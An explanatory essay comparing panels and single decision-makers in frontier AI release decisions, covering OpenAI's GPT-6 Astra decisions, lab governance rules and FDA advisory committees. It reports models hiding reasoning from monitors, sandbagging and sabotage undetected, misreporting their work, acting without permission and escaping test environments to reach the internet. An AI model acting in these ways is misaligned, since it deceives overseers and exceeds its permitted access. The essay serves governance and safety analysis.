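# Panels and single reviewers in frontier AI release decisions

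## What a release decision asks of its reviewers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before one of them offers a new model to the public, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. The release decision is whether to deploy the model, deploy it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Reviewers are the people or AI systems that judge the safety evidence, and a panel is two or more reviewers whose judgments bear on the same release. The decider is the person or body that makes the final decision, whatever the reviewers advise.

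In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It still released the model, with stronger safeguards. By the end of the month it had scrapped the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped it because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

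Whether a panel makes better release decisions than a single reviewer is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the decision involves.

### What the reviewers receive

Some of the material reviewers consider concerns what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling risks of severe harm, staff run automated capability evaluations on every covered model. One set tests whether the model can help with the stages of making a biological weapon, including troubleshooting the laboratory work. Each evaluation has a score, set in advance, at which the model may have reached a danger threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, reviewers can ask for slower work, such as red-teaming (in which human experts try to draw out harmful behaviour), wet-lab studies, or tests by an outside organisation.

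A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, how much risk remains, and the known gaps in the information. Alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, help assess safeguards too, because OpenAI treats a model's reliable obedience to instructions as one possible safeguard against harm the model might cause by itself.

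Reviewers may also get a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. A safety case states its scope (say, a model that anyone with a free account can use), an objective, the arguments that the developer has met the objective, and the evidence for those arguments. In the paper's sketch, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The burden of proof is on the developer, since the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe. A reviewer who gets only test results has to supply the reasoning from "it failed these tests" to "it is safe to release". In a safety case, the developer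 has written that reasoning down, so the reviewer can challenge it.

The easiest safety argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on this argument and later ones to need others, and it no longer works for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. The developer must instead argue that the safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted, and the methods for showing either are new. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover one stage of training and don't cover deployment.

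Specialists also doubt whether safety cases suit frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that engineers designed safety cases for mature technical systems, and that no safety case can rule out a risk nobody has thought of. A polished safety case may therefore reassure people more than it should.

### Who can review a safety case

In principle, a company's own safety team, an ethics board, an outside auditor or a regulator could review the company's safety case. Buhl and colleagues see a trade-off between independence and competence: an ethics board is more independent than the safety team, but its members have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by rerunning selected evaluations, reviewing the whole case, or writing a rival document that argues the system is dangerous.

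*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months on a single published safety case. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicated Gemini fell short.

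The six reviewers challenged the premise about stealth with two cases in which nobody had hidden anything. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. A privileged position and a lapse in ordinary controls were enough to cause the damage. The examples are good, though both were accidents rather than sabotage, and the Knight Capital loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as the threshold for severe harm. They still show that a reviewer can find a flaw in an argument without testing the model.

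The same team could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or which staff would use it for what. It was also unclear whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

Giving reviewers the access insiders have would help with the first of these difficulties, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months, and complains that the access falls short of the employee-level access promised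 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The first assessments concern training and internal use. These assessments may inform a later release decision, but nobody has asked the four assessors to make one.

### Two questions of fact and one of value

Reviewers use all this evidence to judge what the model can do, whether the safeguards hold, and whether the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards (the residual risk) is acceptable.

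A reviewer can be factually wrong about what a model can do. According to OpenAI's evidence, anyone who had judged GPT-6 Astra incapable of attacking well-protected systems would have been wrong. Such mistakes tend to underestimate the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users later find tools and prompts that get more out of the same model, and a model may also underperform in tests on purpose.

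Whether the safeguards hold is also a factual question, and recent evidence is discouraging. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies. A successful attack doesn't necessarily cause serious harm, so the reviewer has to judge how much an attacker gains by it and whether monitoring would catch the attacker in time.

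Whether a risk is acceptable is a different question from how large it is. Suppose two reviewers agree that a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a disaster that kills a thousand people. One thinks the medical and scientific benefits justify the risk, and the other doesn't. More data would not settle their disagreement, because it isn't about the data. For this reason, standard risk management separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad the consequences are, from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with a criterion for what is tolerable. We can ask which reviewer's estimate is more accurate, but it makes little sense to ask the same about their tolerance for risk, at least until someone with the authority to set a criterion has done so.

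Even defining "severe" harm requires such a choice. OpenAI reserves the term for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The DeepMind safety case didn't define it, so the outside reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reasonably argues that society has reached no consensus, so the developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

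In aviation, the regulator (the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States) sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so whether an aircraft meets that limit is a question of fact, though a hard one. Reviewers of AI models mostly work without such a number. OpenAI's advisers judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two people with identical beliefs about a model could interpret that phrase differently. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that it remains unsettled how to combine a cyber risk with a biological one, or whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out releasing the model.

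A release decision can be called accurate only if someone has set a limit on acceptable risk before the review begins. A model is then "dangerous" if its true risk is above that limit and "safe" if it is below. This is a large assumption. It takes the value judgment away from the reviewers and leaves them to judge whether a model exceeds the limit, which evidence from other fields can help answer.

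### Two errors, and how seldom they come to light

With the line in place, a reviewer raises a flag by judging that the model should not be released as proposed. A release decision can go wrong in two ways. It can be a bad release, which puts out a model that was too dangerous, or a false block, which delays or refuses one that was safe enough. Companies worry about both. OpenAI, for example, asks its advisers to keep demands for further action as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. A release with limits can also err in either direction, since the limits may be too loose for a dangerous model or needlessly tight for a safe one.

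| | The company releases it | The company blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Bad release. Harm may follow, or luck may hide the error | Correct. Nothing happens |
| The model is safe | Correct. Usually nothing happens | False block. Nothing happens |

In most of the table's cells, the people involved see nothing happen. A company that withholds a model doesn't learn what it would have done in public, whereas a doctor who orders a biopsy soon learns whether the tumour was malignant. OpenAI hopes to train further on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, but the result will be a different model, and nobody will learn how the withheld one would have behaved with millions of users.

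Releases teach more, though less than one might think. Take a reviewer who considers it an even bet that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of doing visible harm in its first year and a safe one has practically none. The company releases the model and the year passes quietly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model was dangerous is now 0.475 / 0.975, or 48.7%. A year of real-world use has moved the reviewer by little more than one percentage point. (The figures are invented; the rarer the harm, the smaller the movement.)

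A reviewer who flagged every model would never see a case that proved them wrong, and one who passed every model might not see one for years. Good monitoring after release helps with the factual parts of the decision. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers who claim a certain success rate for a safeguard in a safety case track the actual rate in use. This can expose a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed, but it provides no evidence about the models that the company held back.

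Safety cases in general are difficult to study for the same reason. Other industries have used them for decades, and practitioners mostly believe in them, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues attribute this partly to the nature of risk, which makes such evidence hard to produce. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares panels with single reviewers on real release decisions. Most of what researchers know about how groups and individuals compare comes from medicine, drug approval, spaceflight, peer review, forecasting and the psychology laboratory. In several of these fields, people find out sooner whether a judgment was right, which is why the evidence exists but also a reason to be careful about applying it to AI.

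### Five reviewers

A panel may advise or decide. OpenAI's internal safety group, for instance, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership has the final word. When a panel decides, its errors become errors in the release decision. Leaders who only take a panel's advice can ignore a correct warning or overrule a mistaken one, and they may care more about the panel's reasons than its vote count.

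To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose five reviewers examine each model, and each reviewer flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Nobody has measured these rates for real reviewers, and for the reasons above, measuring them would be hard. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one reviewer about a model doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to misjudge it. That is doubtful for people who read the same reports from the same company.

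A single such reviewer is right about 80% of the time, no matter what share of the models is dangerous, but the chance that a flag is correct depends on that share. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, the reviewer flags 8 of them and misses 2. The reviewer also flags 18 of the 90 safe models, so 18 of the 26 flags are false alarms.

When all five reviewers assess a model, a dangerous one draws four flags on average and a safe one draws one. The chance that all five agree about a given model is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, so the panel splits on about two models in three. The procedure for turning a split into a single decision is called the aggregation rule. If two of the five raise a flag, a majority vote clears the model for release, while a veto rule, under which one flag is enough to stop a release, blocks it.

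## Who signs off on a release at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs

OpenAI's internal review panel, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of company leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Under Appendix B of the company's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, the group's chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI has published no voting rule for the group, so two flags out of five would neither clear a model nor block it. The chair may count the flags, weigh the arguments or trust one member over the rest. The group then sends a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model.

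### How a release moves through OpenAI

The group first reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of the automated tests, and judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

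If the model has reached either level, the group reviews the Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group may ask outside specialists for an opinion but doesn't have to.

The group has more than an advisory role on two earlier questions. It decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI builds its tests around these threat models, so it may never test for a danger missing from them.

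The group only advises on releases. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so members can't hold up a launch by withholding their recommendation. Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to mix experience with fresh perspectives, but a member who wants another term depends on the leadership whose plans the group reviews.

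OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or impose a different course, so it could in principle order the release of a model that the chief executive had withheld. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members at that point were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

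OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no waiting period between the chief executive's approval and the launch, so the time directors have to object depends on how early they hear of the decision.

OpenAI tells the public less than it tells its directors. For major launches, it commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations of the model's capabilities and its reasoning for the decision, though it may redact or summarise them. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not offer this to outsiders, who may be unable to tell whether the chief executive followed the recommendation.

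### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, largely to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework does not change who makes the final decision, and it refers readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment. It does add a requirement that OpenAI record in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes.

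The newer framework also covers much smaller disasters. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Reviewers may have to apply both this definition and the Preparedness Framework's to the same release. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion would easily meet the newer definition but fall far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that the Preparedness Framework requires.

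On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two events prompted the rewrite: OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A different sign-off rule would not have helped if everyone involved had also underestimated the model.

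OpenAI promised to involve outside organisations in the rewrite, but no new version appears to have come out by late November 2026. The headings of OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, cover research, internal use, public release and incident response, but not who approves a release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post by IT之家, describes technical measures such as a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but mentions no change to the sign-off rule.

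OpenAI may also add an approval step during training. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. Someone would then have to judge the documentation months before a release decision. For releases, the April 2025 rule still appears to apply, and OpenAI made two contrasting decisions under it in September 2026.

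### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, after an early assessment found that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

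The evidence that Astra could exploit software flaws was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become known more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that, when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

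OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on the safeguards. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built "honeypots", tests designed to tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attacked the security systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. The company added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

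But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI responded that these findings came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

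A reviewer could have accepted all these results and still flagged the release. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the test requests got past the first layer of protection, and the reviewer would have to judge how many of those the other layers would stop. The perfect honeypot score is reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the ability to "reliably" evade detection as one mark of the second of its three tiers for loss of control. Astra "sometimes" evaded the monitors in sabotage tests, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether that is close enough to matter. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

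Reviewers could also have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met its own conditions for a Critical model. In its 2025 framework, the company committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. The post of 1 September describes the protection that a model like Astra needs against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself, and OpenAI could reasonably treat this as the missing standard. But it published the standard in the same post in which it declared that Astra met it, and a standard is more convincing if the developer sets it before knowing how the model will score.

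Under Appendix B, either Sam Altman or someone he had designated approved the release. OpenAI didn't name the approver in either announcement. It wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, without disclosing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone voted or dissented.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't name.

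Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores the model would have needed for honesty about its work and for staying within its task.

In both cases OpenAI compared the new model with the one before it. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the published safety comparisons, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than Astra on two evaluations, and OpenAI withheld it. Two decisions are too few to establish that OpenAI has a rule of releasing only models that behave better than their predecessors. Such a rule would be easy to apply, because reviewers can compare two scores without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. But a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous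 if its capabilities have grown faster than its behaviour has improved.

The timing may also have influenced the decision. On 20 September a model in training had exploited a weakness in OpenAI's network controls to gain limited access to the internet, and IT之家 reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. However, OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to start the day after the cancellation, which gave the company a reason to go ahead with the release.

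Jain explained the decision to the press but may not have made it. The chief executive could have delegated the decision to Jain, made it on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or made it without the group. None of these news reports identifies who made the decision or mentions a vote or a dissent. We therefore can't tell from either Astra decision whether OpenAI's panel judged the evidence better than one person would have.

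### Anthropic's two deciders

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). The Responsible Scaling Officer is also in charge of implementing the policy, which does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

The gap could make a large difference. Suppose each of them is as accurate as the reviewers in the earlier example, flagging 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 20% of safe ones, and suppose again that their errors are independent. The results under three possible readings of the policy would be:

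| If the two disagree | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either officer can stop the release | 96% | 36% |
| The chief executive's view prevails | 80% | 20% |
| The release goes ahead unless both object | 64% | 4% |

On the second reading, the Responsible Scaling Officer can affect the outcome only by changing the chief executive's mind. That reading fits ordinary corporate hierarchy, but the decision to name two people suggests that Anthropic wanted both to agree.

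Anthropic requires additional approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a release decision. A company might argue, for example, that its new model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose a similar risk. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can elect a majority of the board, so the two approvals may be less independent than they look.

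OpenAI allows a similar argument under certain conditions. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic increases the number of people who have to accept the argument, but OpenAI's framework requires no additional approval. The chief executive therefore has the final say on whether OpenAI has met these conditions, unless the board steps in.

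### Other labs

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a committee or similar body. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that approve the company's response to a model near a threshold. DeepMind has not published how many members of such a council must agree, or whether one objection is enough to stop a release.

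Microsoft's arrangement is closer to OpenAI's. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff submit a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, and those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Staff must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so whoever decides has to make a value judgment as well as a factual one.

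Meta and xAI have disclosed less. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, company leaders from several disciplines help assess a model's risks, but the framework has no rule for resolving their disagreements. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 makes individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but does not specify who gives final approval for a release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability through internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed how far companies had turned the intentions in their policies into binding commitments. It concluded that companies keep discretion at key decision points, which limits outside scrutiny, and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions. It also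 found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

The first of these criticisms applies well to OpenAI's sign-off rule, because the chief executive can overrule the panel and the company doesn't promise to reveal when that happens. The second applies less well because the board can reverse a decision, though the board is still part of the organisation whose product it is judging.

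| Company and date of rules | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Published voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | None; the chair settles the group's position |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not specified here | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when comparison with competitors plays a major role | None for a split between the two officers |
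| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Experts from several disciplines | Company leaders | Not specified | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | None |

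## The case for one accountable decision-maker

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, can release a model without winning a vote. A defender of that arrangement can concede that the decider is no cleverer than the panel and still prefer it, because one named person has to answer for the result.

Suppose a panel of five votes four to one for a release that ends in disaster. If any one of the four had voted no, the model would still have been released, three votes to two, so each can truthfully say that their vote made no difference. A sole decision-maker can't say this and, knowing that in advance, has good reason to read the unfavorable results in the appendix and ask why a test is missing.

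The threat of blame is weaker when mistakes rarely come to light, and the decision-maker may have left the company before one does. It therefore makes more sense to hold them accountable for their reasoning than for the outcome. If they sign a written explanation on the day of the release, directors or a regulator can ask about it the next day, even if nothing has gone wrong. Outsiders with questions about the release of GPT-6 Astra still don't know whom to ask.

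A decision-maker who runs the company also gains from the launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release is worth 1 unit each to the company and the public, and that a disaster would do the public 200 units of harm. The company can lose only 20 units before it is bankrupt. The public would want the model withheld if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 200, or 0.5%, but a decision-maker who thought only of the company would release it at any risk below 1 in 20, or 5%. More careful study wouldn't fix this, because that decision-maker would still release the model after correctly estimating the risk at 2%. The company could give the decision to someone whose pay and position don't depend on launches, though in most companies the chief executive would appoint that person too.

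### Seeing all the evidence, and acting on it quickly

One decider can also weigh all the evidence together. Suppose a company tolerates a 1% yearly chance of disaster from a new model. Three specialists review cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful actions by the model itself, and each finds a risk of 0.4%. All three are satisfied, yet the combined risk is about 1.2%, over the limit. One finding can also make another more serious. GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into computers is more worrying because the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A panel can also combine findings if its members read all the evidence, so this is a stronger argument against dividing the review with nobody responsible for combining the results than against panels themselves.

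A single decision-maker can also act faster. If a released model turns out to help attackers, the company may have only hours to restrict it, and one person with authority can order that by phone. Speed matters less for a launch, which can nearly always wait a week. A company could therefore let one person withdraw a model immediately but require more than one person to approve its release.

The decider may also be a worse judge than other reviewers. If one reviewer in a group of five is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%, choosing the best reviewer as decider gives 90% accuracy, while choosing at random gives 74% on average. Companies usually choose by rank, and they could hardly choose by accuracy because reviewers have so little track record. A sensible decider can listen to the best reviewer, but must first work out who that is.

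### Why a larger panel may study less

Economists studying juries have a further argument for small groups. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that a larger jury may decide worse than a smaller one. Paying attention in court takes effort, and every juror benefits from a correct verdict whether they paid attention or not. The larger the jury, the less each juror gains by listening. The Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, leaves out this effect because it takes each juror's knowledge as fixed.

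An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In it, half of all models are dangerous. A reviewer who studies the file is right 80% of the time, and one who doesn't can only guess. The majority decides. Every reviewer wants the right decision, but each counts the effort of studying the file as a loss equal to 9% of what a right decision is worth to them.

Suppose studying the file raises a reviewer's chance of making the right decision from 50% to 80%, and the reviewer thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of a right decision by more than 9 points. Working alone, the reviewer gains 30 points and will study it. On a panel of three, if the other two study the file, the third vote matters only when they disagree, which happens 32% of the time. The gain from studying is then 0.32 × 30, or 9.6 points, which is barely enough. On a panel of five, if the other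 four study the file, they split evenly only 15% of the time. The gain falls to 4.6 points, and a reviewer who weighs only this gain against the effort will not study it.

If every panel member skipped studying the evidence, a single careful vote would be valuable. When all the members behave alike, they end up studying just often enough that the benefit of studying equals the effort it takes.

| Members | Chance that each one studies | Chance that the majority is right |
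|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 54% | 78% |
| 7 | 19% | 63% |

If all five members of the middling panel had studied, it would have been right 94% of the time, but it does slightly worse than a single reviewer. The panel of three does best, so with these numbers the argument favours a small panel over a single reviewer. If the cost of studying rises to 14%, the panel of three is right only 69% of the time and the single reviewer does best.

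The result also depends on members failing to coordinate. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, pointed out that jurors might settle into different roles, with some paying attention and others not. Accuracy then rises to a maximum at a certain jury size and stays there as the jury grows. In the example, if three of the five agree to study and the other two abstain, the panel is again right 90% of the time. A chair could get much of this benefit by making named members responsible for studying the file.

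Other theoretical work favours small groups. Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, let members talk before deciding and still found that the best group is limited in size. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, considered paying committee members and concluded that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly. Neither result shows that the best size is one.

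*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) examines how a committee's voting rule affects the information its members gather. Members gather too little because everyone shares the benefit of what one member finds out, so a good rule has to encourage them to gather information as well as count their votes. Persico showed that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. If the status quo is that the model stays unreleased, a veto rule imposes this kind of requirement, which is a reason for concern about using one when reviewers rely on new and unreliable tests.

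Reviewers of AI releases may have more reason to study the file than the jurors in the model. They are paid to read it, and colleagues may notice if they haven't. A member who finds a serious flaw can also change four other votes by explaining it, which is a much stronger reason to study than the chance of breaking a tie. But safety files are long and technical, and it is hard to tell whether someone who speaks fluently about a file has read it carefully.

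Drug regulation may have the same problem. *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* (Sutter, 2026) reports an official's complaint that too many advisory committee members at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, don't do their homework before meetings. One official's complaint can't show that the size of the committees is to blame. People skip their reading for many reasons, including being busy, which could also affect a chief executive deciding alone. In the example, a sole decider also stops studying once the cost passes 30%, and the whole decision then rests on a guess.

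### One decider with a panel of advisers

The usual compromise is for a panel to advise and someone else to decide. The FDA has worked this way for decades. Its advisory committees consist mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They discuss a drug in public and usually vote on it, but FDA officials make the decision and don't have to follow the vote.

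In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare, or 88%.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed within a year | FDA agreed as of November 2022 |
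|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second committee vote replaced.)

A year after the vote, the FDA was about as likely to have followed a negative vote as a positive one. A difference appeared later, as it approved drugs that its advisers had opposed. Approval took a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, and in that time the manufacturer may have produced better evidence. Many of the approvals that followed a negative vote therefore weren't a rejection of the advice, though in some cases the FDA plainly did reject it. It approved two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for trial results as its advisers had wanted.

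When the FDA approved a drug that a committee had opposed, it usually hadn't asked a committee to review the drug again first. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets this as a way to avoid outside scrutiny and protect the agency's reputation. The figures are compatible with that interpretation but don't establish the motive.

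The advice may not have changed the decision in all of the 88% of cases where the FDA and its advisers agreed. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the agreement: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the committee to favour the answer it wants. None of the figures measures whether the votes were right. A decision-maker can also use advisers to deflect blame. The FDA has publicly cited favourable votes to bolster its credibility, for instance when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children.

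The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The committee voted almost unanimously against it, but the FDA approved it in June 2021. The agency used accelerated approval, which is for drugs that improve a measurable sign of disease (here, amyloid plaque in the brain) before anyone has confirmed that patients benefit. Daval and colleagues cite the fallout as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification.

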